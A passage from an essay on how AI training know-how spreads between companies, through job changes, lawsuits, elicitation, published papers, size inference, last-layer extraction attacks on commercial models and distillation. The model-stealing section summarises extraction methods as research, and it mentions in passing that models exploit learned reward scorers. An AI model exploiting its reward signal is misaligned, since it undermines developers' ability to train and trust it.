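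MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that written instructions work best for people who already share most of the writer's background, because they can fill the gaps themselves. A rival that already trains frontier models is in that position, so a lack of tacit knowledge would probably delay it by only weeks or months. A government starting a laboratory from nothing might be delayed by years. The need for tacit knowledge therefore gives the least protection against the rich rivals that have the most use for stolen methods.

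### What this means for protection

Where the protection holds, it makes people more attractive targets than files. A stolen design document covers only the questions its author thought of, while an employee can look at a failed run and suggest what to check. The laser builders kept calling their hosts, which suggests that a source who stays in touch is considerably more useful than a single leak. Iran appears to have followed this logic when it brought in a former Soviet weapons scientist to teach its engineers about detonators. An AI company's rivals can often get the same help legally by hiring its employees. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated human intelligence (spying through people) as highly feasible for attackers at every skill level, from amateurs to the most capable states.

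A company also can't list everything it needs to protect. It can label documents confidential and have employees sign agreements covering information it knows to be sensitive, but the laboratory with the crucial transformer could have done neither, since nobody there thought the transformer was important. Before the failed run, nobody at Hugging Face would have listed random seeds as a secret. The engineers involved presumably now check the seeds whenever they split a model across chips, and will keep doing so in their next jobs. US trade secret law would probably treat that habit as a skill learned on the job, which it doesn't protect.

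Some of the scientists Collins interviewed protected their know-how without any list or paperwork. They answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, and visitors rarely knew what to ask. Collins learned of the tactic only through detailed technical questioning. The tactic also slows down people on the same side. Collins estimated that the group defeated by the electrodes lost perhaps six months and £2,000 because British laboratories did not share what they knew.

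An internal playbook helps new staff and makes a company less dependent on a few veterans, but it would also be one of the most useful things a thief could take. AI coding agents now produce something similar as a by-product. Liu and colleagues point out that when researchers work through an agent, the session records the instructions, failed experiments and abandoned ideas as text. A thief who got those logs would have much of what the laser builders could learn only by visiting, so a company that keeps them should guard them at least as closely as its code.

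## How does know-how travel when researchers change jobs or talk?

Because so much of the know-how is in researchers' heads, an AI company probably loses more of it through ordinary resignations than through crime. A researcher who joins a rival still remembers what they learned, and the law lets them use much of it.

An engineer may use general skill in a new job, but not the old employer's files or specific secrets, even memorized ones. Knowledge of failed experiments is harder to classify as skill or secret. If the old team spent three months on an idea that failed, the engineer will naturally steer the new team away from it, perhaps with one remark in a meeting. The old employer would have trouble finding out, and more trouble showing that the advice came from a secret rather than from experience.

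### Noncompete agreements

A noncompete agreement avoids this sorting problem by temporarily barring a move to a competitor. California has refused to enforce almost all noncompetes since 1872, with an exception for people who sell a business. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California.

California's courts also reject the "inevitable disclosure" argument, which employers can make in many other states. The argument is that the new job is so similar to the old one that the employee cannot help using the old secrets. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, an analysis by the Boston law firm Beck Reed Riden, explains that a California appeals court rejected this argument in 2002 because it would turn ordinary employment contracts into noncompetes. Under California law, the old employer has to show that somebody wrongly acquired, disclosed or used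 a secret, not just that the employee knows it.

Most other US states enforce noncompetes that a court finds reasonable. The Federal Trade Commission tried to ban them nationally in 2024, but a federal judge in Texas struck the rule down before it took effect, and the agency dropped its appeal in 2025. English courts will enforce a noncompete that goes no further than necessary to protect a legitimate business interest. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that London-based Google DeepMind was holding some departing staff to six-month noncompetes, and some senior researchers to year-long ones, while continuing to pay them. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind researcher then at Microsoft, wrote that people contacted him every week in despair about the clauses. Chinese law allows noncompetes of up to two years for senior managers and technical staff, as long as the employer pays them during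 that time.

Three secrets that each make training 1.5 times as efficient are together worth between 4 and 18 months of progress, depending on the estimate, so a one-year noncompete may or may not outlast them. The researcher's general skill would be slightly out of date after that year but mostly intact, so a noncompete protects specific recipes much better than it protects general skill.

### Does mobility spread knowledge?

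In her 1994 book *Regional Advantage*, the economic geographer AnnaLee Saxenian compared Silicon Valley with Route 128, the technology corridor around Boston. The two regions started with similar strengths, but by 1990 Silicon Valley exported more than $11 billion of electronics a year and Route 128 only $4.6 billion. Saxenian attributed much of the difference to culture. In the 1970s, more than 35 percent of employees in Silicon Valley's electronics companies changed jobs each year, and engineers talked freely with former colleagues at rival firms. Boston's companies were more self-contained and expected loyalty.

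The legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that the law mattered more than culture, because Massachusetts enforced noncompetes and California did not. Comparing two regions can't settle whether he was right. In 2006, Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer used national survey data to compare more regions. They found that college-educated men in the computer industry changed employers more often in Silicon Valley than in the industry's clusters outside California, but about as often as in other Californian clusters. That fits Gilson's explanation, since those clusters shared Silicon Valley's law but not necessarily its culture. Outside the computer industry, Californians did not change employers more often than other Americans, so the law can't be the full explanation.

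In 1999, Almeida and Kogut checked whether later patents citing important semiconductor patents came from the same region more often than chance would predict. They also traced the careers of the engineers who held the major patents. Knowledge stayed local in only some regions, most clearly Silicon Valley, and local transfer was stronger where engineers moved between firms more often. This is a correlation, which might arise because a booming region attracts both mobile engineers and citations.

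Evidence closer to an experiment comes from Michigan, where the legislature repealed a ban on noncompetes in 1985, apparently by accident, as part of a larger reform. Marx, Strumsky and Fleming found that inventors there then changed jobs about 8 percent less than inventors in states that kept their bans, with a bigger drop among narrow specialists. Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei later studied every change in state noncompete law from 1991 to 2014 and found that a typical move toward stricter enforcement led to 16 to 19 percent fewer patents, weighted by citations, over the next ten years.

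These studies provide good evidence that mobility helps a field as a whole, but less about what one company loses when one person leaves. Patents are also an awkward measure for AI, because a patent publishes the invention, so algorithmic secrets never appear in the data. The job changes that make the industry more inventive also make it harder for any one laboratory to keep a method to itself.

### How often AI researchers move

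SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks technology workers' careers, reported in May 2025 that 80 percent of employees at Anthropic stay for two years, compared with 78 percent at Google DeepMind, 67 percent at OpenAI and 64 percent at Meta. Engineers at OpenAI were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as the reverse, and at DeepMind the ratio was nearly 11 to one. Part of that imbalance reflects Anthropic's fast growth, since a company that hires heavily takes more people from everyone.

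Researchers also move in clusters. A Meta memo that Wired published in mid-2025 listed eleven recruits for a new "superintelligence" team, seven of them from OpenAI, including people who had worked on its reasoning models. In January 2026, two co-founders of Thinking Machines Lab, a startup led by OpenAI's former technology chief, returned to OpenAI.

The retention figures give a rough idea of how long a widely known method can stay inside one company. Suppose that a share $s$ of employees stay for two years, that they leave at a steady rate and that their decisions are independent. If $n$ people know a secret, the chance that at least one of them leaves within $T$ months is

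$$1 - s^{\,nT/24}.$$

At OpenAI's rate, if three people know a secret, there is about a one in four chance that at least one of them will leave within six months. If fifty people know it, the chance is above 99 percent, and even at Anthropic's rate it is about 94 percent. Not everyone who leaves joins a rival or talks, but friends often leave together, and rivals recruit the people who know the most valuable things. Noncompetes aside, a company should probably assume that for any method its engineers use every day, a former employee who knows it will be working elsewhere within a year.

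### xAI against Li and OpenAI

Companies can still sue over trade secrets. Such suits have become popular because competition for engineers is fierce and legal protection for AI technology is limited, lawyers said in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*. Two linked suits by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, show what such a case can and can't cover.

On 28 August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI, alleging that Li had uploaded its entire source code to a personal cloud account. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) claims breach of Li's confidentiality agreement, theft of trade secrets, violation of California's computer-access law, and fraud. Five days later a judge issued a restraining order after Li's lawyer conceded it at the hearing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025). The order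 barred Li from any role at OpenAI until xAI confirmed that Li no longer had its confidential information, and OpenAI withdrew the offer. Courts can act quickly when files are copied, because copying leaves a record that a company can show to a judge.

Then xAI sued OpenAI itself. Eight engineers and executives had left xAI for OpenAI in the summer of 2025, and xAI accused a second one of copying source code. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 but let xAI try again. She wrote that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI" (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code*, 2026).

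The second attempt centered on a job interview. Li had been a senior engineer on reinforcement learning and post-training for xAI's Grok 4 model. OpenAI asked Li to present a past project, as it does with many candidates, and engineers working on the same subjects attended. According to xAI, the slides covered its training recipes, which of them had worked best, and what had gone wrong in post-training. xAI also says the first slide contained the words "confidential material".

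Lin dismissed the case for good on 15 June 2026 in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend*. She held that asking a candidate about past work is a routine part of hiring and doesn't amount to encouraging them to reveal secrets. She also held that xAI had not plausibly alleged that the interviewers knew, or should have known, that they were hearing secrets. xAI did not say how detailed the talk was, file the slides or allege that Li had shown them. The interviewers might have taken "confidential" to refer to Li's agreement to keep OpenAI's recruiting process private, or to internal xAI information that fell short of a trade secret.

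She gave a second ground. Under the federal statute, a company misappropriates a secret by acquiring, disclosing or using it, and she read "acquiring" to require active conduct. Merely listening to xAI's secrets would not have been enough, even if OpenAI's engineers had recognized them.

Lin was deciding only whether xAI's allegations, taken as true, could support a case, so the ruling doesn't establish that nothing leaked. Nobody has tested in court what Li said, and a company that knowingly used what it heard could still be liable. But if other courts follow her, an interviewer can ask a rival's engineer for a technical talk and lawfully remember the answers, provided the interviewer doesn't ask for secrets. The order also gives companies a reason to avoid learning whose secrets they are hearing. Law firms advise companies to ask new recruits to certify that they hold nothing confidential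 from a former employer. *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector*, by Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk, gives this advice. Such a certificate helps honest employers, but a dishonest one could also use it to claim ignorance.

The restraining order against Li had also weakened the case against OpenAI. Because Li never started work there, xAI had no basis for claiming that OpenAI had used Li's knowledge.

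Proving use would have been hard anyway. Beck Reed Riden describes how plaintiffs usually prove it. In one case, a rival's software had the same odd bugs as the original. In another, a self-driving startup showed advanced abilities ten weeks after an employee had left the plaintiff, and an expert testified that nobody could have developed them independently in that time. Neither kind of evidence works well in AI, because every leading company improves quickly and a stolen learning rate can't be seen in the product.

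The firm also points out that AI developers admit they don't understand how their own models work. But a plaintiff doesn't need that understanding to show where a model's training recipe came from, which the developer's code history and experiment logs would probably record. The plaintiff can't see those logs, though, until a judge lets the case proceed.

### The Google engineer

The criminal case against Linwei Ding went much further, because it too involved files. Prosecutors said that Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019, began moving the company's confidential files to a private Google Cloud account in May 2022 and had transferred over 500 of them a year later. According to the indictment, Ding copied text into a note-taking app on a company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those, which helped Ding avoid detection.

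The files covered the hardware and software that let Google train large models, including its custom chips, its networking cards and the system that coordinates thousands of chips. Meanwhile, one Chinese company offered to make Ding its chief technology officer, and in 2023 Ding founded another company, Zhisuan. Documents showed plans to replicate and upgrade Google's platform for China, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026).

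In January 2026, after an 11-day trial, a jury found Ding guilty of seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage carries up to 15 years in prison per count, compared with 10 for theft of trade secrets, and requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Judge Vince Chhabria found too little evidence of that and threw out all seven espionage counts on 20 August, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

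The theft convictions stood even though the defense had argued that Ding never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents (Bloomberg Law, *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*, 2026). On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year less a day in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. Reports of the fine differ: Miller (2026) gives $2,500 and Business Today $25,000. Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has since sanctioned Ding's business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

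The theft itself was easier to prove than xAI's claims against OpenAI, because prosecutors could show the jury more than 100 Google documents. Even so, more than two years passed between the first indictment, in March 2024, and the sentence. By then many secrets about training methods would have lost their value, although designs for chips and data centers probably stay valuable longer. The sentence of under a year may also do little to deter other engineers.

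Apple's July 2026 suit against OpenAI and two former Apple employees also centers on files, but these are about hardware. Apple alleges that one of the former employees kept a company laptop and used an authentication bug to download dozens of confidential documents, according to The Irish Times' *Apple sues OpenAI and two former employees* (2026).

### Engineers who trade on purpose

Know-how can move between companies without anyone changing jobs. In 1987 the economist Eric von Hippel published a study of American steel minimills, small plants that melt scrap in electric furnaces. He interviewed managers at about ten companies, including the largest, and found that nearly all the companies traded production know-how with other mills, often direct rivals. An engineer with a problem would call an acquaintance at another mill who had probably seen it before. Some mills trained a competitor's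 workers or sent their own staff to help set up unfamiliar equipment. No money changed hands, but the engineers kept a rough account of favors and would stop answering someone who took advice without ever giving any.

Von Hippel used a simple model to explain why trading know-how could be profitable. Two firms each hold one piece of know-how. Having a piece is worth $r$, and being the only one to have it is worth an extra $d$. The table shows what the first firm earns.

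| | Rival shares | Rival stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm shares** | $2r$ | $r$ |
| **Firm stays silent** | $2r + d$ | $r + d$ |

In a single exchange, silence always earns $d$ more, so neither firm shares. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by defecting but both do badly if both defect. If $r$ is larger than $d$, both firms would be better off sharing. They can manage it when they expect to deal with each other again, because a firm that cheats loses its rival's help in the future. If each firm values the next exchange at a fraction $\delta$ of the present one, and a single refusal ends the trading for good, sharing lasts as long as

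$$d \le \delta r.$$

We would expect engineers to trade know-how that is useful but gives little competitive edge. Most know-how for solving furnace problems was like that, and steel is heavy enough that many mills sold mainly to nearby customers, which kept the edge small. A later survey of the steel industry by Stephan Schrader found that engineers mostly did consider their employer's interests and were less willing to help direct competitors.

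The same reasoning predicts a lot of trade in AI, but only in certain kinds of know-how. Knowledge of a bug in public training software is ideal to trade, since fixing the bug saves weeks and being the only one to know about it wins no customers. A new way to train reasoning models is a poor thing to trade, since being the only company to have it for months could bring in a large share of the market. Leading AI companies also sell similar products to the same customers worldwide, so $d$ is generally higher for them than it was for the mills.

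Researchers trade know-how as individuals, and their interests differ from their employers'. A researcher who explains a method to a friend gains goodwill, a favor in return and perhaps a future job offer, while the employer bears the loss. The friend still owes the favor if the researcher changes jobs, so the researcher has reason to value future exchanges more than the company does. Researchers at rival laboratories often studied together, share houses in San Francisco and meet at the same conferences, so they have plenty of chances to repay each other. They are likely to trade more than their employers want, even if each tries to be sensible about it.

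### Careless talk

Much information leaks without anything being traded for it. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it declined to describe the model's design, citing competition and safety. Three months later George Hotz, the founder of an AI hardware startup, said on a podcast that GPT-4 was a mixture-of-experts model with eight parts of 220 billion parameters each. Soumith Chintala, who helped create PyTorch and then worked at Meta, wrote that he might have heard the same, and that people passed such information around but didn't want to say it aloud. OpenAI did not confirm the figures, so they may be wrong in detail. The episode still shows how a company's undisclosed design choice could become common gossip among its competitors' staff within a few months.

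Leopold Aschenbrenner complained in *Situational Awareness* that researchers talk about secrets at San Francisco parties. His essay argues for much tighter security, so he had reason to dwell on bad examples, but he had also worked at OpenAI. A careless remark can reveal something about research plans to a rival without describing any method, as when someone says their team has stopped working on an approach.

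Conversations at work now also leave written records that can be stolen. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details of its technology from an employee discussion forum. The hacker reportedly did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models, but employees had described some of that work in their messages.

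The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues ranked human intelligence (getting secrets from people) as the highest-priority threat, ahead of hacking. They worried especially about casual conversations, conference talks and social contact. The study lists 44 ways to steal a method. Several that were not on RAND's earlier list for model weights, such as shoulder surfing and recruiting former employees, need no break-in. The experts thought even an amateur with a few days and $1,000 could exploit a former employee. They were judging what an attacker could do, and nobody has counted how often secrets leak this way. Companies have little reason to publish a count, and they would miss most cases anyway.

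### Deliberate elicitation

Elicitation is a conversation that one person steers toward a secret while the other believes they are just talking about work. The best-documented examples come from other industries. In 2017 Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, used a false name to arrange for a GE Aviation engineer to give a talk at a university in Nanjing. GE Aviation made jet engine fan blades from composite materials that rivals had struggled to copy. After the paid trip, Xu began asking for specific design information. By then the company and the FBI were watching. Belgian police arrested Xu in 2018, and an American court later sentenced him to 20 years in prison.

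The early steps would have looked normal to any AI researcher. Universities invite people to speak, pay their travel and ask follow-up questions. Recruiters write to strangers, and the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said in 2023 that Chinese agents had covertly approached more than 20,000 people in the UK online. Job interviews are particularly well suited to drawing out secrets, because candidates want to impress and interviewers are supposed to ask about their work. Under Lin's reasoning, such routine questions create no liability for an honest company. But a dishonest one could interview ten engineers from the same rival, hire none of them and combine their answers.

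A former colleague asking about a bug, a stranger at a conference and an intelligence officer may all ask the same question, and the engineer can't reliably tell them apart. Careless talk usually brings the company nothing in return, as friendly exchange at least does, but the listener may not understand or remember it. Someone practicing elicitation knows what to ask, writes down the answers and can return with better questions, much as the laser builders telephoned their hosts after a failed attempt. If the questioning is skillful, the engineer may never realize it happened and so won't report it.

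## What can outsiders work out from papers, reports and the models themselves?

A rival can learn about a company's methods without talking to its employees. AI companies have to release products to earn money, and they publish test scores to sell them. Even a release that doesn't explain the methods shows other researchers what is possible.

The fact that an idea works is the weakest signal an outsider can get, but it can change what a rival is willing to fund. Suppose a company thinks an idea has a one in ten chance of working, a trial costs $10 million and success would be worth $50 million. The trial would return $5 million on average, so the company should spend the money elsewhere. If a competitor then shows that the idea works, and the company now thinks it has an even chance of matching it, the average return rises to $25 million.

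### From o1 to R1

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1. On AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high school students, o1 solved 74 percent of the problems on its first try, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o solved 12 percent.

The announcement, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), attributed the gain to large-scale reinforcement learning on the model's chain of thought, the text it produces while working. One chart showed accuracy rising with more of this training, and another showed it rising with more time spent on each question. The announcement also included several complete chains of thought, in which o1 catches its own mistakes and tries another approach. OpenAI did not describe the rewards, the practice problems or the algorithm. OpenAI (2024) described the method in much the same few words in its document on o1's safety tests.

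Rivals quickly caught up with OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek opened a preview of its own reasoning model to the public in November 2024, ten weeks after OpenAI announced o1, and released the finished model, R1, in January 2025. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi k1.5, China's next o1 competitor* (2025) reported on 21 January that a second Chinese company had a model to match o1. Both companies published their training methods.

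The reward in DeepSeek's recipe is surprisingly simple. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started from the company's existing base model and had it write 16 answers to each question. Software checked whether each answer was correct and in the required format. The algorithm, GRPO, then compared each answer's reward $r_i$ with the rewards of the whole group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}.$$

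Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and only correctness counts, each correct answer has an $A_i$ of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. DeepSeek repeated this for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question, or about 5.3 million answers in total. The model's AIME score rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, and its answers grew longer, though DeepSeek hadn't asked for that.

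The output of this first version, R1-Zero, was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek fixed that with a few thousand example conversations, a reward for staying in one language and further rounds of training. The paper gives the learning rate, the batch size and the length limits, so a competent team could start from working settings.

Moonshot used a different algorithm. *Kimi k1.5* (Kimi Team, 2025) reports that the company removed questions a model could guess correctly within eight tries without any reasoning, because the model could be rewarded for lucky guesses. The company also added a penalty for long answers, but only after the early part of training, because the penalty slowed learning at the start.

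It's hard to say how much o1 helped. Moonshot's Kimi team cited OpenAI when it introduced the idea of training chains of thought this way, and wrote that earlier published work "has not produced competitive results". So o1 may have been Moonshot's best evidence that the approach could work. But DeepSeek had published GRPO, one of the main tools, in February 2024, seven months before o1, and might have built R1 anyway.

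### Did DeepSeek copy?

OpenAI researchers reportedly suspected that DeepSeek had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (September 2025), DeepSeek told the referees who reviewed its paper for *Nature* that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that some of the web pages used to train the base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but they say DeepSeek did not include such text on purpose.

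DeepSeek has not released the training data, so outsiders can't check whether it includes copied examples. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the referees, could not be certain either, but thought that other laboratories' replications showed the recipe probably works without them. The replications are decent evidence that DeepSeek didn't need to copy, but weaker evidence that it didn't. OpenAI also showed users only a summary of o1's reasoning, which would have made o1 an awkward source of worked examples, though its older models had no such restriction.

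### What companies and their staff publish

OpenAI and Google used to disclose much more about their models. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size (175 billion parameters), the mix of training text and the training compute. Google's 2022 paper on PaLM also gave the model's size, 540 billion parameters. By 2023 both companies had stopped disclosing model size. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) quotes the GPT-4 report of March 2023, which withholds the architecture, model size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method. It also quotes the PaLM 2 report, which withholds size and architecture.

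Research papers also became scarcer. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had tightened its internal review of papers and was holding back "strategic" generative AI papers for six months. One researcher there said they could not imagine Google publishing the transformer paper today.

Individual researchers still reveal useful information in public statements. Noam Brown, known for building AI systems that play poker, announced in July 2023 that he was joining OpenAI to make the reasoning methods used in such games work more generally. He added that much slower and more expensive answers could be worth it for a problem like finding a cancer drug. This fairly described the main selling point of o1, which OpenAI released 14 months later. After the release, Brown and two colleagues discussed backtracking and the gains from longer thinking in the Sequoia Capital podcast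 episode *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*.

Such clues can also mislead. In 2023 Lightman and other OpenAI researchers published a paper on scoring each step of a model's reasoning instead of just the final answer. Game-playing systems like the ones Brown had built search through possible moves. An outsider combining these clues could reasonably have guessed that o1 needed a step-by-step scorer and a search procedure, and spent months building both. The Kimi team matched o1's scores without either, and DeepSeek avoided learned scorers for reasoning problems because models learn to exploit them. The guess may still have been right about o1, since OpenAI has never published how it built the model.

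Patents help outsiders less because they are published late. The US patent office normally publishes an application 18 months after filing, and by then the company has usually shipped the method or moved on to another. Google's patent on the transformer came out well after the paper that described it.

Job adverts are a quicker but vaguer source. An advert for engineers to build practice environments for reinforcement learning shows that a company is putting money into them, and a sudden run of such adverts shows that the work is growing. Adverts rarely describe methods, and companies can word them as broadly as they like. They are probably most useful for confirming rumors.

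### Prices, speed and size

A larger model needs more memory and more calculation for each word, so it usually costs more and runs more slowly. Outsiders can therefore estimate a model's size from its speed and published price. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) puts the uncertainty in these estimates at a factor of two or more, because outsiders don't know which chips the company uses, how many requests it processes together or how heavily it compresses the model. Companies can also sell at a loss or a large profit.

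Li proposes asking the model obscure questions instead. A model can't deduce the year in which a little-known university opened, so it has to store the fact. If a model stores at most $b$ bits of knowledge in each parameter, then $F$ bits of facts require at least

$$N \ge \frac{F}{b}$$

parameters. Estimates of $b$ run from about 2 to 4. Li tested 93 open models of known size on a set of 1,400 questions and used the results to estimate the size of closed ones. The estimates can be off by about a factor of three in either direction, which is worse than the estimates from prices, but they don't depend on any guess about the company's hardware.

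Outsiders can also use Li's questions to work out how two models are related. Models that give the same *wrong* answers to obscure questions probably share weights or a common ancestor. An outsider can therefore often tell whether a new version is a full retraining or an old model with new post-training, which would help a rival decide what to copy.

*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) estimates a model's minimum size from how well it predicts the next word in famous books. Nearly every company trains on *Alice in Wonderland*, for example, and larger models predict its text better. The minimums for 21 closed models suggest that some companies have made their models much larger with each generation while others have kept to a strict limit. Nikolić notes that without knowing a model's size, nobody can tell whether it is good because of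 better methods, better data or more parameters. Rivals who learn that a small model has excellent scores can infer that there is a method worth looking for.

### Recovering part of a model

Carlini and colleagues went further and extracted exact numbers from commercial models. Just before a language model produces a word, it holds a list of $h$ numbers, where $h$ is the model's width, typically a few thousand. The last layer, a matrix $W$, turns that list into one score for every token in the vocabulary, often 100,000 or more. If an outsider collects the score lists for many different prompts as the columns of a matrix $Q$, then

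$$Q = W H,$$

where the columns of $H$ are the hidden lists. The score lists are very long, but they contain only $h$ independent directions. So after about $h$ prompts, every new list is a combination of earlier ones, and the point at which this starts to happen is the width. The same calculation gives the last layer itself, except for a change of coordinates that no outsider can undo.

The researchers got OpenAI's permission before trying this on its models. For under $20, they recovered the whole last layer of two small ones, ada and babbage, and found that their widths were 1,024 and 2,048. Finding the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 cost about $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed the GPT-3.5 widths and asked the researchers not to publish them. The researchers saw no obvious way to get past the last layer, because the layers beneath it don't combine in this simple way.

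The attack relied on two features that let customers see and adjust the probabilities of likely words. OpenAI and Google changed both features after the researchers warned them. Other companies followed, and most now reveal only the probability of the word the model produced.

That made the attack much harder but did not rule it out. Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, used this single probability to estimate a model's width, and the delay before its first word to estimate its depth and total size. In tests on 32 open models, their width estimates were off by 23 percent on average, and their depth and size estimates by about 53 percent for models with more than three billion parameters. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) extends the original mathematics to show that the scores can reveal a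 narrow layer just beneath the last one.

| Method | What the outsider sees | What it reveals | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices and speed | Price list, response speed | Total size | 2x or more |
| Carlini and colleagues | Probabilities of likely words, which the outsider can adjust | Width and last layer | Almost none |
| Ellis and colleagues | One probability per word, response times | Width, depth, total size | 23% for width, about 53% for the rest |
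| Li | Text | Total size | About 3x either way |
| Nikolić | Text | Minimum size | Gives a lower bound only |

All five methods reveal facts about the finished model, but none reveals how it was trained. A rival that knew the exact width of GPT-3.5 would still have had to work out how to train it.

### Copying the answers instead

A rival that can't work out a recipe can sometimes get much of the benefit by training on the outputs of the resulting model. This is an ordinary technique called distillation. The original version, from 2015, trained a small model to match a large one's predictions, but today distillation usually means having one model write training examples for another. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026), who directs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board, notes that Google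 makes its cheap Gemini Flash models by distilling larger ones.

The student picks up the teacher's behavior, including its style, the form of its answers and, if the teacher shows its work, its way of solving problems. In DeepSeek's own experiments, a small model did better when trained on R1's worked solutions than when trained with the reinforcement learning recipe that had made those solutions possible. An open model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 percent on AIME after training on the solutions, while a model of the same size reached only 47 percent after R1-Zero's reinforcement learning.

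But the examples don't show how the teacher was trained. A reader couldn't work out from R1's answers that DeepSeek compared them in groups of 16, or what learning rate it used. A rival also needs its own base model to train on the examples, and imitation alone can't improve that model once it matches the teacher. The rival then has to wait for a better teacher or learn to train one. Toner similarly argues that distillation can speed up or replace some steps of training, mainly producing data, but can't steal a model outright.

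Anthropic reported in 2026 that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude that it judged to be attempts at distillation. That averages under 700 exchanges per account, which a busy customer might also reach, so a company that blocks such accounts aggressively will block some honest customers. Toner thinks that distillation has clearly helped Chinese developers, that public information doesn't show how much, and that it's unlikely to be the main reason they keep up.

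Final answers are useful to a rival training its own model, but worked solutions are more useful, which helps explain why OpenAI hid o1's reasoning. The company cited the user's experience, its own competitive advantage, and the chance to monitor the raw reasoning for signs of manipulation, which works only if OpenAI doesn't train the reasoning to look good. Customers still paid for the hidden text, which the programmer Simon Willison found frustrating, as he wrote in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*.

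Companies can also keep the whole model private for a while. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) points out that leading models spend months in internal use before release. During that time, rivals have no outputs to copy and may not know what the model can do.

### How much does closing these sources slow rivals?

Secrecy at one company loses much of its value once a competitor publishes an equivalent. Hiding its method gave OpenAI a lead of about four months over DeepSeek's R1. Hiding its models' reasoning then became much less useful, because R1 shows its reasoning in full. *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* notes that DeepSeek's license also lets anyone use R1's outputs for distillation. A developer that wanted worked solutions in 2025 could get good ones for free, and needed OpenAI's only if they were better. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific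 American that almost all of that year's work on reinforcement learning for language models might have drawn on R1 in some way.

Restricting access to probabilities worked better. Ellis and colleagues found that their attack needs more than 200 billion tokens for models with billions of parameters. At a dollar per million tokens, a rough estimate of a model's width would cost over $200,000, whereas Carlini and colleagues paid a few hundred dollars for an exact one. Few rivals would have paid either price, though, because the information was never very valuable.

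Computer security researchers have long distrusted protection that depends on hiding how a system works. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, trace the objection to the 19th-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued that a system should stay safe even when the enemy knows its design. They accept that hiding a design can slow attackers down, but think it is a poor main defense. The argument fits model weights well, since a company can disclose how it secures them and still keep them secret. It fits research methods less well, because the design is itself the secret, and no separate key would protect it once it was known.

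The o1 case probably also makes secrecy look weaker than it is, because reasoning was unusually easy to notice from outside. If OpenAI has also had a training trick since 2024 that leaves no visible trace, there would be no paper about the failure to guess it. Silence protects tricks like that far better than it protected o1, and a rival would do better to hire someone who knows them than to study the model.

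## How often do rivals find the same idea on their own?

A company can stop every leak and still lose its lead, because a rival may find the same method independently. Trade secret law gives the company no claim when that happens. How long a secret lasts therefore depends partly on how often rivals find the same ideas on their own.

### Lists of coincidences

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently at about the same time. According to AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions exist and doesn't depend on any one inventor. In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton collected more than 260 cases. He noted that scholars had been independently identifying this pattern since at least the early 19th century.

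In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2011), Stanford law professor Mark Lemley argued that separate teams invent almost every significant new technology at nearly the same time. He also cited evidence that 90 to 98 percent of modern patent suits target independent inventors, not copiers. Those inventors did not necessarily have the same idea as the patent holder, though, because a broad patent can cover quite different products.

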